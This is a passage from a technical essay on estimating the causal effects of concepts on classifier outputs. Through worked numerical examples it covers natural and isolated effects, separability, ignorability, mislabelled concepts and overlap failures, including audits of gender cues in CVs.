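| not optimistic, no positive emotion | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Among optimistic letters, 90% express positive emotion, so their mean score is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75. Among the other letters, 30% do, so their mean score is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.425. The natural effect of optimism is the difference, 0.325.

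For the isolated effect, P\* is the mix in the whole collection, where 60% of letters express positive emotion. Optimism raises the classifier's output by 0.20 for letters with positive emotion and lowers it by 0.05 for letters without it, perhaps because cheerful forecasts sound insincere in those letters. The isolated effect is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × (−0.05) = 0.10.

Both numbers are correct, but they apply to different decisions. If the charity is choosing between two agencies, one whose letters resemble the optimistic ones in the collection and one whose letters resemble the rest, it should expect their scores to differ by 0.325. If it plans to add an optimistic sentence to its existing letters, it should expect a gain of 0.10, assuming the sentence doesn't also make the letters warmer.

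For a classifier, the natural effect equals ConExp, the conditional difference from the first worked example. Texts that have the concept already come with the remainder that usually accompanies it, so averaging their scores gives the first term of the definition directly. A classifier scores whatever it receives, but people choose what to read, so the two can differ for human readers, and Lin and colleagues need a randomized experiment to remove the influence of that choice. In the car example, the natural effect of "car" is 0.69, and the isolated effect over all images is 0.05, the same as the CaCE.

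A concept's effect can be hard to interpret when separated from the concepts that usually accompany it, which is a reason to estimate their combined effect. In their 2023 paper, Lin and colleagues argue that this is true of optimism because it nearly always occurs with positive emotion. Their 2025 paper starts from a case where the combined effect is not enough. Machine-generated texts that contain factual errors may also contain inflammatory language, and someone who knows only the combined effect on readers can't tell whether to act on the errors, the language or both.

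The argument for the natural effect is strongest when changing the concept also causes the other features to change. In the portraits, age was the only source of the difference in grey hair, so the natural effect equals the total effect, 0.36. Parking a car does not cause bicycles to appear, so in that example the natural effect does not predict the result of any intervention on cars. The letters might be like either case. A writer who tries to be optimistic may well become warmer too, but optimistic letters might also come mostly from charities with good news to report, and telling a writer to be optimistic will not produce good news. The definition of the natural effect does not distinguish between these possibilities.

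### The rest of the input is part of the question

The figure of 0.10 depended on the choice of P\*. Different choices give different isolated effects for the same classifier and the same concept:

| Letters supplying the rest of the text | Share with positive emotion | Isolated effect of optimism |
|---|---|---|
| all letters in the collection | 0.6 | +0.10 |
| letters that are already optimistic | 0.9 | +0.175 |
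| letters that are not yet optimistic | 0.3 | +0.025 |
| formal appeals to foundations | 0.1 | −0.025 |

The sign changes when fewer than 20% of the letters express positive emotion. More data would not show which row is right, because each row measures a different effect. A charity that wants to know how much its optimistic letters gain from their optimism needs the second row, and one planning to rewrite its gloomier letters needs the third.

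The second row also shows why the natural effect is 0.325. Optimism accounts for 0.175 of it. The remaining 0.15, which is (0.9 − 0.3) × (0.60 − 0.35), is the difference the warmer company would make even if no letter were optimistic.

Lin and colleagues call the isolated effect over the whole collection the *isolated average treatment effect*, and the effect over texts that have the concept the *isolated average treatment effect on the treated*. Any other collection of texts can also supply P\*. Lin and colleagues estimate the first effect for Amazon reviews and the second for Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, because the second is less vulnerable to failures of overlap. That is a sensible statistical reason to switch, but switching also changes the question. In the letters, it would raise the answer from 0.10 to 0.175.

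Lin and colleagues (2023) studied responses to hateful comments on Reddit and on Gab, a site some users move to after other platforms block them, and found that effects differed significantly between the two collections.

Like the weights over realizations in the previous section, P\* has to be specified when stating an effect. The weights determine which car goes into a photo, and P\* determines which photos the car goes into.

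An analyst also has to describe the rest of the text to hold it fixed, and no description of a text is complete. In the Amazon test, Lin and colleagues generated the number of "helpful" votes for each review from ten word categories, so they knew the isolated effect of each category. They then estimated the effect of one category while accounting for two to nine of the others, and the estimates came closer to the true effect as that number grew. No such list of what matters exists for real reviews, and anything the description leaves out can vary with the concept unnoticed.

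### Separability

Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, turn the demand that a concept can change alone into a formal assumption. In their setting a language model writes or reproduces texts, such as the candidate biographies of the previous section, and survey respondents rate them. The concept might again be a military background. Their U is narrower than the one above, since it contains only the other features that influence the rating. They call these the *confounding features*. They assume that the rating depends on the text only through C and U, and that C and U are *separable*, which has two parts:

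- The concept is not a function of the confounding features. Knowing everything else that matters about a text must not settle whether the concept is present.
- The confounding features are not functions of the concept. Changing the concept must not change anything else that matters.

The first part implies overlap, which a later section covers. It fails when a concept is mutually exclusive with another or made up of others. If we know that a photo was taken in the daytime, we know that "night" is absent, and if we know every component of a paper's rigour, we know how rigorous it is. The second part fails when the concept affects other concepts, as age affects hair.

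A concept can be correlated with a confounding feature without violating the separability assumption. Imai and Nakamura illustrate this with six short sentences, in which the concept is a male pronoun and the confounding feature is the word "lawyer" or "doctor". Two thirds of the sentences with one of these words have a male pronoun, compared with one third of the others. But "He is a lawyer" can become "She is a lawyer" without changing the profession, so the concept is separable.

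In their failing example, the concept is the honorific "Mr." and the confounding feature is a male pronoun. The table gives both versions of their four sentences. The last column adds an invented classifier whose score rises by 0.05 for "Mr." and by 0.20 for a male pronoun.

| With "Mr." | With "Mrs." | Does the male pronoun change? | Score with "Mr." minus score with "Mrs." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Park loves his children. | Mrs. Park loves her children. | yes | 0.25 |
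| Mr. Lee met with the team. | Mrs. Lee met with the team. | no | 0.05 |
| Mr. Zhou said he would pay. | Mrs. Zhou said she would pay. | yes | 0.25 |
| Mr. Li met him. | Mrs. Li met him. | no | 0.05 |

An editor who changes the honorific in the sentences about Park and Zhou also has to change the pronoun to preserve the meaning. Imai and Nakamura attribute this to grammar, but the problem is closer to meaning. "Mr. Park loves her children" is grammatical, but it is about some other woman's children. An editor can therefore keep the pronouns, which changes who the sentence is about, or change them too, which measures the combined effect of the honorific and the pronouns.

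Letting the pronouns change with the title gives an average effect of 0.15, which is the effect of marking the person as a man by every means the sentence requires. Using only the sentences about Lee and Li gives 0.05, the true contribution of "Mr.", but only for sentences in which no pronoun refers to the person named. This restriction changes P\*, which matters if the classifier treats such sentences differently. If the classifier ignored pronouns, they would not count as confounding features and separability would hold. Separability therefore depends on the concept, the language and the classifier together.

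Separability depends on whether an edit can change the concept without changing the other feature, so checking it requires looking at the edits. A table of which features occur together would not have revealed the problem. In the original versions of the four sentences, "Mr." and "Mrs." each appear once with a male pronoun and once without, so the honorific and the pronoun are uncorrelated. In the six sentences that satisfy separability, the concept and the confounding feature are correlated.

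### Gender in a CV or a photo

Gender is a harder case than the word "Mr.", because everyone agrees on what the word is but not on what gender is. Goyal and colleagues studied how the concept "male" affects a classifier for "doctor", and described the ideal intervention as replacing every male doctor in a photo with a female doctor dressed and positioned in the same way. They treat this as technically difficult, while others deny that it is an intervention on gender at all.

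Paul Holland argued in 1986 that causes are things that could, at least in principle, be treatments in an experiment. He and Donald Rubin coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation". As Zhang and Zhang report his position, it must be possible to expose every unit to each cause, which rules out a person's unchangeable attributes. Even if we imagine race as assigned at conception, nearly everything else about a person comes after it, so a researcher who adjusts for income or health adjusts for possible consequences of race. Adjusting for much of a CV raises the same problem for gender. Judea Pearl disagrees about manipulation, and holds that our inability to manipulate something is no reason to deny that it is a cause.

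Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the assumption of *modularity*, which both sides of that dispute share. Under modularity, each arrow in a causal diagram stands for a separate mechanism that could be altered without changing the others. A diagram with an arrow from sex to choice of department therefore treats sex as a trait that a person has first and that then causes its effects. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what makes sex a social category. Being a woman, as a social status, partly consists in how other people treat women and what they expect of them. If that is right, varying sex while holding all of this fixed would vary a bodily feature that no longer has its social meaning. They would replace the causal diagram with a diagram of what constitutes the category, and base arguments about fairness on that.

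*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) responds to worries like Holland's by shifting the treatment from traits to perceptions, a move Zhang and Zhang later applied to text. An experimenter can't reassign a defendant's race but can change what a decision-maker takes it to be. The shift also gives the treatment a time, which Greiner's *Timing Is Everything* places at the moment the decision-maker first perceives the trait, so anything already settled by then is safe to hold fixed. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) takes a related approach, splitting race into elements and treating exposure to a racial cue as the cause.

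Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that the question of what to hold fixed also arises for the perception of race. Studies have found that names associated with Black people trigger beliefs about social class and criminal record, so a prosecutor who reads such a name in an arrest file may form these beliefs. A researcher who wants the effect of perceiving race should let the beliefs vary if they are part of that perception, and hold them fixed if they are separate from it. Data on charging decisions don't settle which is right, because that depends on a theory of what race is.

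### What carries over to a classifier

Holland's requirement is easy to meet when the unit is a file instead of a person. An auditor can submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name, and the classifier will score both. Whether an applicant could have been of another gender does not matter for this experiment. The auditor still has to decide what to change in the file, however. Here are three edits to one woman's CV, with invented changes in the score of a classifier that recommends candidates for interview:

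| Edit | What still marks the applicant as a woman | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| replace her first name with a man's | pronouns in a quoted reference, a women's rowing team, maternity leave | +0.02 |
| also change the pronouns and the rowing team | maternity leave | +0.05 |
| also replace eighteen months of maternity leave with work | nothing | +0.12 |

Adjusting for a concept's consequences is a problem for only some questions about this table. Changing the name on an existing CV does not change the applicant's job history, and the classifier uses only the text. The auditor can therefore hold the rest of the file fixed without bias, and the +0.02 is exactly the effect of the name on this CV. The same adjustment would cause bias if the auditor asked how the classifier would have scored the CV the applicant would have written had she been a man. Answering that requires a model of schooling,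 hiring and family life, which access to the classifier does not provide.

Greiner and Rubin's proposal carries over in part. Each row of the table involves changing a cue in the file, which is the classifier's equivalent of changing what a decision-maker perceives. Their rule about timing has no obvious counterpart, because an image classifier receives all the pixels of a photo at once, so no moment of first perception separates the features before it from those after it. The auditor has to separate them through the choice of edit instead, which is another reason to report exactly what the edit changed.

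Modularity holds for the words of a CV in a way that it may not hold for a society. Anyone can replace a name and leave the other words unchanged, and f assigns a score to any text that results. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to how the swap is interpreted, not to whether it can be done. The swap can show that changing the name adds 0.02 to the classifier's score. Concluding that being a man adds 0.02 also requires a theory on which a first name stands in for gender, while the rowing team and the maternity leave merely accompany gender. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* raises the more general doubt of whether any manipulation could change only a person's race and keep every other factor fixed.

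The 2024 argument about perception concerns human minds, and we can't assume that it holds for a trained network. It may also matter less for a network. If the network has learned to associate certain names with lower pay or longer career breaks, that association affects its output whenever the name appears, so the +0.02 already includes it. We only have to decide whether to control for features written in the file, such as the maternity leave.

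The reason to hold those features fixed is often moral or legal. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann note that researchers who adjust for a feature may be relying on an unstated view about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. An auditor who stops at the first row of the table has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that marking an applicant down for maternity leave does not treat women worse. That audit could find a difference of exactly zero even if the classifier's penalty for maternity leave keeps this applicant from getting an interview.

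## Ignorability: when other features of the input distort the comparison

An auditor who edits a CV can leave the rest of it unchanged, but one who has only a collection of labelled photos must choose which photos to compare. The comparison is misleading if the photos with the concept also differ from the others in ways that affect the score. Ignorability is the condition that rules out such differences.

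In a medical study, a confounder is usually a fact about the patient, such as wealth, that affects both the chance of taking a drug and the patient's health. A classifier's score depends only on its input, so the time of day or the photographer's taste can affect an image's score only by changing the pixels. Confounding therefore has to come from other features of the input that tend to accompany the concept and that the classifier uses.

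In the image model of Goyal and colleagues, the score that an image would get under concept value c is

Y(c) = f(g(c, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε₂))

This score varies with the other concepts C₁ to Cₖ and with the noise ε₂. In the model, ε₂ is independent of every concept, but the same function h generates C₀ and the other concepts, and they may be correlated. Among images with the same values of C₁ to Cₖ, the potential scores vary only with ε₂, which is independent of C₀. Ignorability therefore holds given all the other concepts, but it can fail given only some of them.

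A feature distorts the comparison only if it is correlated with the concept in the photos being compared and affects the score. Whether it affects the score depends on the classifier, so the same photos can give a fair comparison for one classifier and an unfair one for another.

The coloured-bars experiment by Goyal and colleagues shows that the conditional difference, ConExp, can reveal little about a network. Each image contains one horizontal or vertical bar, either red or green, and a network classifies its orientation. Goyal and colleagues varied how often each colour went with each orientation, trained a network on each mix, and measured the true effect of colour by recolouring the bars. The last column below is a separate calculation of the ConExp of a network that always gets the orientation right and ignores colour, assuming the two orientations are equally common.

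| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | ConExp | ConExp if the network ignored colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The last two columns nearly agree, so an analyst could have predicted ConExp from the mix of images without running the networks. The true effect, however, ranges from 0 to 0.58.

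In this table, a strong correlation between colour and orientation during training leads the network to rely on colour, which is a real effect that an audit should find. The same correlation in the audit images makes red and green images differ in orientation, which distorts the comparison. The auditor cannot undo the training but can choose audit images with equal numbers of red and green bars in each orientation, and the simple comparison would then give the true effect.

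### Adjusting for the whole input

Since everything that matters to the classifier is in the image, it might seem safest to adjust for the whole image. That would mean comparing images that have identical pixels but different concept values:

E[f(I) | C = 1, I = x] − E[f(I) | C = 0, I = x] = f(x) − f(x) = 0

If the image is held fixed, a concept has zero effect on the output of any classifier, even one that detects only cars, because the concept can affect the output only through the image.

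Adjusting for only part of the image can cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose a classifier adds 0.05 to its score for cars entirely because of the shadow under them. An auditor who adjusts for shadows would estimate an effect of zero, even though adding a car and its shadow to a photo raises the score. A numerical summary of the whole image, such as a network's internal representation, is likely to contain many such traces of the car. The auditor needs to adjust for features that accompany the concept but not for those that the concept produces.

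### The adjustment formula

Let W stand for those accompanying features. As the Background section showed, ignorability and consistency together make E[Y(c) | W = w] equal to E[Y | C = c, W = w], the mean observed score of photos that have concept value c and are alike in W. Averaging over the values of W gives the adjustment formula, which Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018), in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, derive for a general treatment:

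E[Y(c)] = Σ_w E[Y | C = c, W = w] · P(W = w)

An auditor can compute every term on the right from labelled photos and their scores.

In the car example, W records whether the photo contains a bicycle. The formula averages the four scores as the intervention in the Background section did, giving 0.55 with a car and 0.50 without. The difference of 0.05 is the true effect, which the auditor has found without editing a photo. ConExp gave 0.69 because it weights the same scores by how common bicycles are within each group, whereas the adjustment formula uses the same weights for both groups. The result is the isolated effect from the previous section, with the rest of the input drawn from the whole collection.

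An equivalent method reweights the photos. The *propensity score* is the probability that the concept is present given W, here 0.9 for photos with a bicycle and 0.1 for the others. Each photo with a car gets a weight of one divided by its propensity score, so a photo with a car and no bicycle gets a weight of 10. The weighted mean for cars is 0.45 × 0.95 / 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.15 / 0.1 = 0.55, as before. Photos without a car get a weight of one divided by the probability of having no car given W.

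In practice, analysts estimate both the scores within each group and the propensity scores, and either estimate can be wrong. Lin and colleagues combine them in a *doubly robust* estimator, which gives the right answer if either one is correct. It starts from a model's predicted scores and adds a weighted average of the prediction errors. Suppose an auditor's model leaves out bicycles and predicts 0.87 for any photo with a car and 0.18 for any photo without one, so its predicted effect is 0.69. If the propensity scores are right, the weighted errors average −0.32 for photos with cars and +0.32 for photos without, and the corrected estimate is 0.69 − 0.32 − 0.32 = 0.05.

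This protects against a badly fitted model, but it does not help if W lacks a feature that matters, because the predictions and the propensity scores are then both based on an incomplete W.

### A feature that nobody labelled

Suppose that the dataset has labels for cars and bicycles but not for whether the photo shows a paved street. Streets make cars more likely, and the classifier responds to them. It works as follows:

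- It starts at 0.89 if there is a bicycle and at 0.09 if there is not.
- It adds 0.10 if the photo shows a street.
- It subtracts 0.03 if there is a car, perhaps because cars hide parts of other objects.

Whether or not there is a bicycle, 90% of the photos with a car show a street, compared with 10% of the photos without a car. The average score for photos with a bicycle and a car is 0.89 + 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.95. For photos with a bicycle and no car, it is 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.90. For photos without a bicycle, the average is 0.15 with a car and 0.10 without a car.

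These are the four scores of the original example. An auditor who adjusts for bicycles will again report an effect of +0.05, but the true effect is now −0.03. Street labels would show the reversal:

| Photo shows | Score without a car | Score with a car |
|---|---|---|
| bicycle, street | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| bicycle, no street | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| no bicycle, street | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| no bicycle, no street | 0.09 | 0.06 |

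Cars lower the score in every row, but they appear to raise it when the auditor merges the street photos with the others, because most photos with cars are from streets.

The bias that remains after adjusting for bicycles is 0.05 − (−0.03) = 0.08. It equals the effect of a street on the score (0.10) times the difference in how common streets are in photos with and without cars (0.9 − 0.1), so it would be zero if either factor were zero. The original ConExp of 0.69 is the sum of −0.03 from cars, 0.08 from streets and 0.64 from bicycles.

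The auditor could not have worked out from the cars, bicycles and average scores which of the two classifiers produced those scores. Wood-Doughty and colleagues state formally the general point that if a confounder is unobserved, no function of the joint distribution of treatment and outcome gives the distribution of the outcome under intervention. The auditor has identified a descriptive fact, that photos with cars score 0.05 higher than photos without cars that are equally likely to contain a bicycle.

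The auditor can also give a range for the effect. As shown in the Background section, if scores lie between 0 and 1 and the auditor assumes nothing else, the effect of cars lies between −0.155 and 0.845. Bicycle labels don't narrow this range, because they add no information about the score a photo without a car would get if it had one. Further assumptions can narrow it. For example, if the auditor can establish that the unlabelled features together never change the score by more than 0.10, the bias can't exceed 0.10 and the effect lies between −0.05 and 0.15. The later section on checking the assumptions covers bounds of this kind.

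An auditor has an advantage over an epidemiologist here because the auditor can experiment on the classifier. Replacing the background in a few photos would reveal that streets raise the score, and the auditor could then label which photos show streets. But this works only for features someone thinks to test. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021), a paper on explaining language classifiers, gives an example of a feature that is easy to overlook. If one doctor sees more patients with severe depression, a classifier trained on clinical notes might learn to treat that doctor's verbose style as a sign of depression. An auditor who measured the effect of a symptom mentioned in the notes would then partly measure the doctor's style, unless the data recorded who wrote each note.

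### What the writer intended and what the reader perceives

Labels can also describe something other than the concept the auditor has in mind. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, distinguish the property a writer intends a text to have from the property a reader perceives in it. Someone may try to write a polite email and produce one that seems curt, and a reader can't tell from the text alone which tone they intended.

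Reading as polite and trying to be polite have different effects on a classifier. Suppose its scam score is 0.10 lower for emails that read as polite than for otherwise similar emails. Suppose also that 80% of writers who try to be polite produce an email that reads as polite, compared with 10% of other writers, and that trying changes nothing else in the text. The effect of reading as polite is then −0.10, and the effect of trying to be polite is −0.10 × (0.8 − 0.1) = −0.07.

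Readers' labels and the emails' scores can identify the first effect if the auditor adjusts for the other relevant features of the text, but they cannot identify the second. With exactly the same emails, labels and scores, the second effect would be −0.10 if emails read as polite exactly when their writers had tried to be polite. The auditor would need data on the writers, ideally from an experiment that tells a random half of them to be polite. The instruction would then be independent of everything else about the writers, so the difference in mean scores would be the effect of the instruction, without any adjustment.

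For most audits of a classifier, perceived politeness is the better target, because the classifier receives only the text. A company deciding whether to train its staff in politeness would instead need the effect of writers trying to be polite. Perceived politeness also depends on the readers. Annotators who find "kindly" courteous would label the same emails differently from annotators who find it suspicious, so each group's labels would define a different concept.

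### Labels from an error-prone classifier

Concept labels in large datasets often come from another classifier, which makes mistakes. Wood-Doughty and colleagues consider a study of smoking and lung cancer in which the hospital has no record of who smokes, so a text classifier infers it from discharge notes. They warn against treating the inferred values as true.

How much label errors distort the comparison depends on which labels contain them. The table uses the original car example, where cars add 0.05 to the score and streets have no effect. The errors are unrelated to the score once the true label is known.

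| Labels | Effect of cars after adjusting for bicycles |
|---|---|
| all labels correct | 0.05 |
| car labels miss 20% of cars and mark a car in 10% of photos without one | 0.02 |
| 10% of bicycle labels wrong | 0.44 |

Errors in the car labels mix photos with and without cars, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Errors in the bicycle labels do far more damage. Photos with a bicycle but no car make up only 5% of the collection, and nine-tenths of them, or 4.5% of the collection, have the right bicycle label. Photos with neither make up 45%, and a tenth of them, another 4.5% of the collection, are wrongly labelled as having a bicycle. So among photos labelled as having a bicycle, only half of those without a car have one, compared with almost 99% of those with a car. The auditor believes the two groups match on bicycles, but most of the confounding remains.

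If the error rates are known, the auditor can correct for them. Let ε be the share of photos with a car that the labels miss, and δ the share of photos without a car that the labels wrongly mark. If the labels mark a share q of some group of photos, the true share of photos with a car in that group is

(q − δ) / (1 − ε − δ)

The labels mark 73% of the bicycle photos in the table as having a car, and (0.73 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 0.90, which is the true share. Applying the same correction at each level of the score recovers the average scores with and without a car, and so the effect. Wood-Doughty and colleagues use a correction from Pearl that allows the error rates to differ between groups and outcomes. The rates must be conditioned on the true label, as above, although the definitions printed in their paper condition on the assigned label.

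If the error rates are known, the effect is identified even when none of the photos under study has a true label, but estimating it is harder. Wood-Doughty and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data and on Yelp reviews, where the treatment was a positive star rating and the outcome was whether other users marked the review as useful. The corrected estimates varied enormously. On the simulated data, using the inferred labels without correction worked better, probably because the text classifier was nearly perfect there.

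They blame division by small numbers, combined with error rates estimated from a small sample. For example, suppose a poor car detector misses half of the cars and marks 40% of the photos without one. Among the photos without a bicycle, 10% contain a car and the detector marks 41%. If the auditor estimates the false-alarm rate as 42% instead of 40%, the formula estimates that −12.5% of these photos contain a car, which is impossible. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest bounding the error instead, by applying the correction with a range of plausible error rates and reporting the resulting range of effects.

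It may be better to have people label a random sample of the photos. Wood-Doughty and colleagues also study data in which only some records include the true label. The effect is then identified if, given the other observed variables, the chance that a label is missing does not depend on its true value. Labeling a random sample guarantees this. In their experiments, the correct model for missing labels performed best or tied for best and was much more stable than the correction for errors.

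### Does random assignment of texts to annotators help?

In many language datasets, annotators label randomly assigned texts. Lin and colleagues argue that this makes the labelling a randomized experiment and removes all confounding from outside the text. They cite widely used benchmarks for sentiment, question answering and inference as examples.

This is correct about confounding outside the text. If people chose their own reading, cheerful people might choose optimistic letters and also give higher ratings to everything. Random assignment breaks that link. But it assigns whole letters, so readers who get an optimistic letter also get whatever else such letters tend to contain. Suppose the charity in the previous section sent its letters to randomly chosen readers, who reacted exactly as the classifier does. Readers of optimistic letters would give ratings 0.325 higher on average, although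 the isolated effect of optimism is 0.10. The difference comes from the positive emotion that usually accompanies optimism, and recruiting more readers would not remove it.

Lin and colleagues state ignorability as Y(x) ⊥ a(X) | aᶜ(X), where a(X) is the concept and aᶜ(X) is all of the remaining text. They consider this condition commonly satisfied and see consistency as the main difficulty, because analysts can use only an approximation of the remaining text. It seems clearer to call this a failure of ignorability, because analysts adjust for the approximation, and ignorability given all of the remaining text does not imply ignorability given an approximation of it. The street example has the same structure, with bicycle labels as the approximation. Lin and colleagues themselves analyse the resulting error as omitted variable bias, the usual name for the bias from leaving a confounder out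 of an adjustment.

For a classifier, random assignment adds nothing, because there are no readers whose choices could cause confounding, but the auditor still has to deal with correlations among features of the text.

### Choosing what to adjust for

The choice of W depends on assumptions about how the concepts arise. In their running example, Feder and colleagues ask whether a classifier that predicts the sentiment of news articles responds to a politician's presence or to the adjectives writers use about that politician. In their graph, both concepts affect the text, and a dashed line between them shows that one may cause the other or that they may share a common cause. Because of this link, they control for the politician when estimating the effect of the adjectives. Without it, comparing articles with and without positive adjectives would give that effect directly.

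The answer depends on the causal graph, as an invented example shows. A classifier scores articles for negative sentiment, adding 0.30 if an article contains harsh adjectives and 0.10 if it mentions a certain politician. Half of the articles mention the politician, and 70% of those contain harsh adjectives, compared with 30% of the rest.

| Concept | Unadjusted difference | Difference after adjusting for the other concept |
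|---|---|---|
| harsh adjectives | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| the politician | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The adjusted figure is the effect of the adjectives, because changing an article's adjectives does not change its subject. The politician's effect is less clear, because it depends on why articles about him use harsher words. If writing about him leads journalists to choose harsher words, 0.22 is the total effect of the subject and 0.10 is the part that does not pass through the adjectives. If newspapers hostile to him both cover him more and write more harshly about everyone, the choice of subject does not change the adjectives, and its whole effect is 0.10. The same articles and scores are consistent with both explanations.

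Some concepts confound each other because of how they are defined. Feder and colleagues also study topics, using a standard model that describes each text as a mixture of topics whose shares sum to one. If a review becomes less about films, it has to become more about something else. They control for the topic second most associated with the same kind of product, but their model has 50 topics, and the share of any of the others could increase instead.

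Feder and colleagues retrain a language model instead of using the adjustment formula. The retraining removes information about the concept under study while keeping information about a chosen control concept, which plays the role of W. They then compare the classifier's outputs with the original and retrained models. The retrained model mostly kept the control concepts, since its accuracy in predicting them fell by only 2 to 10 percentage points, but they acknowledge that it might have lost other concepts they did not test. They defend explicit graphs by arguing that an analyst who draws none still makes assumptions about the world, without stating them.

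The framework of Bjøru and colleagues makes a strong assumption of this kind, that the labelled concepts are independent of everything else that shapes the image. This rules out unlabelled confounders. The street example breaks the assumption because cars are labelled, streets are not, and the two are correlated. In their demonstration on photos of celebrities, each with 40 labelled attributes, they build the causal model from the attributes that correlate most with the one being classified and assume that the rest are independent of these. Selecting attributes this way is reasonable, since a classifier is likely to use features that predict its label, but it doesn't make the selected attributes independent of the ones left out.

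Bjøru and colleagues also compare their results with TCAV, the correlation-based method that gave colour the highest possible score in the bars experiment. TCAV measures the share of images whose score would rise if the network's internal representation moved slightly in the direction associated with a concept. For a classifier of attractiveness, TCAV gives arched eyebrows a score of 0.995 for women whom the classifier had called unattractive. But when Bjøru and colleagues used a generator to add arched eyebrows to such photos of young women, only 3.4% of the classifications changed. They suggest that correlated concepts might explain the discrepancy. That is possible, but because TCAV measures how many scores would rise and not by how much, a tiny increase for nearly every woman would produce both figures without any confounding.

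In *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2021) try to remove the confounding from the concept labels with a two-stage regression borrowed from economics. They use the class label as an *instrument*, a variable that is related to the concept but not to the confounder. The first stage predicts the concept from the class label, and the second uses that prediction in place of the original annotation, so that only the variation linked to the class label remains. This can work without a label for the confounder, but it requires the further assumption that the class label is a valid instrument. That assumption fails in the street example, because streets appear in 82% of the photos with a bicycle and in 18% of the others.

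## Overlap: when the input already determines the concept

An auditor who worries about unlabelled confounders such as streets could try to adjust for everything in the photo. Ignorability is then guaranteed, because two photos with the same pixels get the same score. But overlap, the condition that every kind of photo turns up both with and without the concept, fails. The pixels determine whether there is a car, so the propensity score given the whole photo is 1 for every photo with a car and 0 for every other photo. The same problem arises with text, since two identical emails are either both polite or both not.

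The previous section showed that holding the whole image fixed gives an effect of zero for any classifier. That calculation took the difference between two averages and assumed both were defined, but one of them covers no photos.

Adjusting for a few features keeps overlap but may miss a confounder. If the analyst adjusts for the whole input instead, no confounder is missed, but there are no examples with the same input and different values of the concept to compare. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, call this overlap violation "apparent" because it can disappear when they stop adjusting for parts of the text that ignorability does not require. Some violations are real, though, and no choice of features removes them while preserving ignorability.

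### Two concepts that never occur apart

The bicycle classifier from the first worked example adds 0.05 for a car. Suppose that cars appear in every bicycle photo and no others. Half of the photos contain both and score 0.95, while the other half contain neither and score 0.10. The auditor has bicycle labels, and ignorability holds given them. But the adjustment formula requires the mean scores of photos with only a car and photos with only a bicycle, and the collection has neither.

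The auditor knows only that the two concepts together account for a gap of 0.85. If their effects add up, any split of the 0.85 fits the data:

| Effect of a car | Effect of a bicycle | Implied score, car only | Implied score, bicycle only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

If the auditor doesn't assume that the effects add up, and knows only that scores lie between 0 and 1, they can conclude only that the effect of cars is between −0.075 and 0.925.

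Statistical software may still return a single answer. A linear regression with a small penalty on its squared coefficients gives 0.425 for each concept, because the penalty is smallest when the two coefficients are equal. This equal split comes from the penalty and is not evidence of each concept's separate effect on the classifier.

Overlap can also fail on one side only. Suppose cars appear in 90% of the bicycle photos and still in no others. Every photo with a car then has counterparts with a bicycle and no car, so the effect of cars on the photos that have them is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The effect over all photos remains unidentified, because we have no classifier score for a car without a bicycle. Similarly, the isolated effect on texts that have the concept is less vulnerable to overlap failures than the effect over the whole collection, because it requires only that whatever accompanies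 the concept sometimes occurs without it.

If overlap barely holds, the effect is identified but hard to estimate. Suppose cars appear in 99.9% of the bicycle photos and 0.1% of the others. Among 10,000 photos, half of them with bicycles, about five show a bicycle without a car, and each gets a weight of 1,000. If one of the five is blurred and scores 0.40 instead of 0.90, their mean falls to 0.80 and the estimated effect of cars rises from 0.05 to 0.10.

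Statisticians therefore often assume *strict overlap*, meaning that the propensity score stays between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2021) explains that ordinary overlap is enough for identification. But unless the analyst restricts how outcomes can behave, an estimator needs strict overlap for its error to shrink reliably at the usual rate of one over the square root of the sample size.

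### More features, less overlap

Analysts often defend ignorability by adjusting for many features. But as D'Amour and colleagues point out, each added feature also makes the concept easier to predict, which makes overlap less plausible.

A small calculation shows how quickly weakly predictive features can together nearly determine a concept. Suppose half of all photos contain a car, and each of 100 features appears in 60% of the photos with a car and 40% of the others. Suppose also that the features are independent of each other within each group. One feature moves the propensity score only from 0.5 to 0.6 or 0.4. With ten features, a typical photo with a car has six of them, which gives odds of 1.5² to 1 and a propensity score of 0.69. With all 100, it has 60 of them, which gives odds of 1.5²⁰ to 1, about 3,300 to 1, and a score of 0.9997.

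D'Amour and colleagues turn this into a general bound. Under strict overlap, the difference in feature means between units with and without the treatment, averaged over p features, has an upper bound that shrinks like 1/√p when the features are not too correlated. With η = 0.1, equally common concept values and uncorrelated features of equal variance, the bound is 2.67/√p standard deviations. That is 0.27 for 100 features and 0.04 for 4,096, the length of the vector that the language model Llama 3 8B uses to represent a word fragment. With thousands of features, strict overlap requires photos with and without a car to be almost identical on average in everything else.

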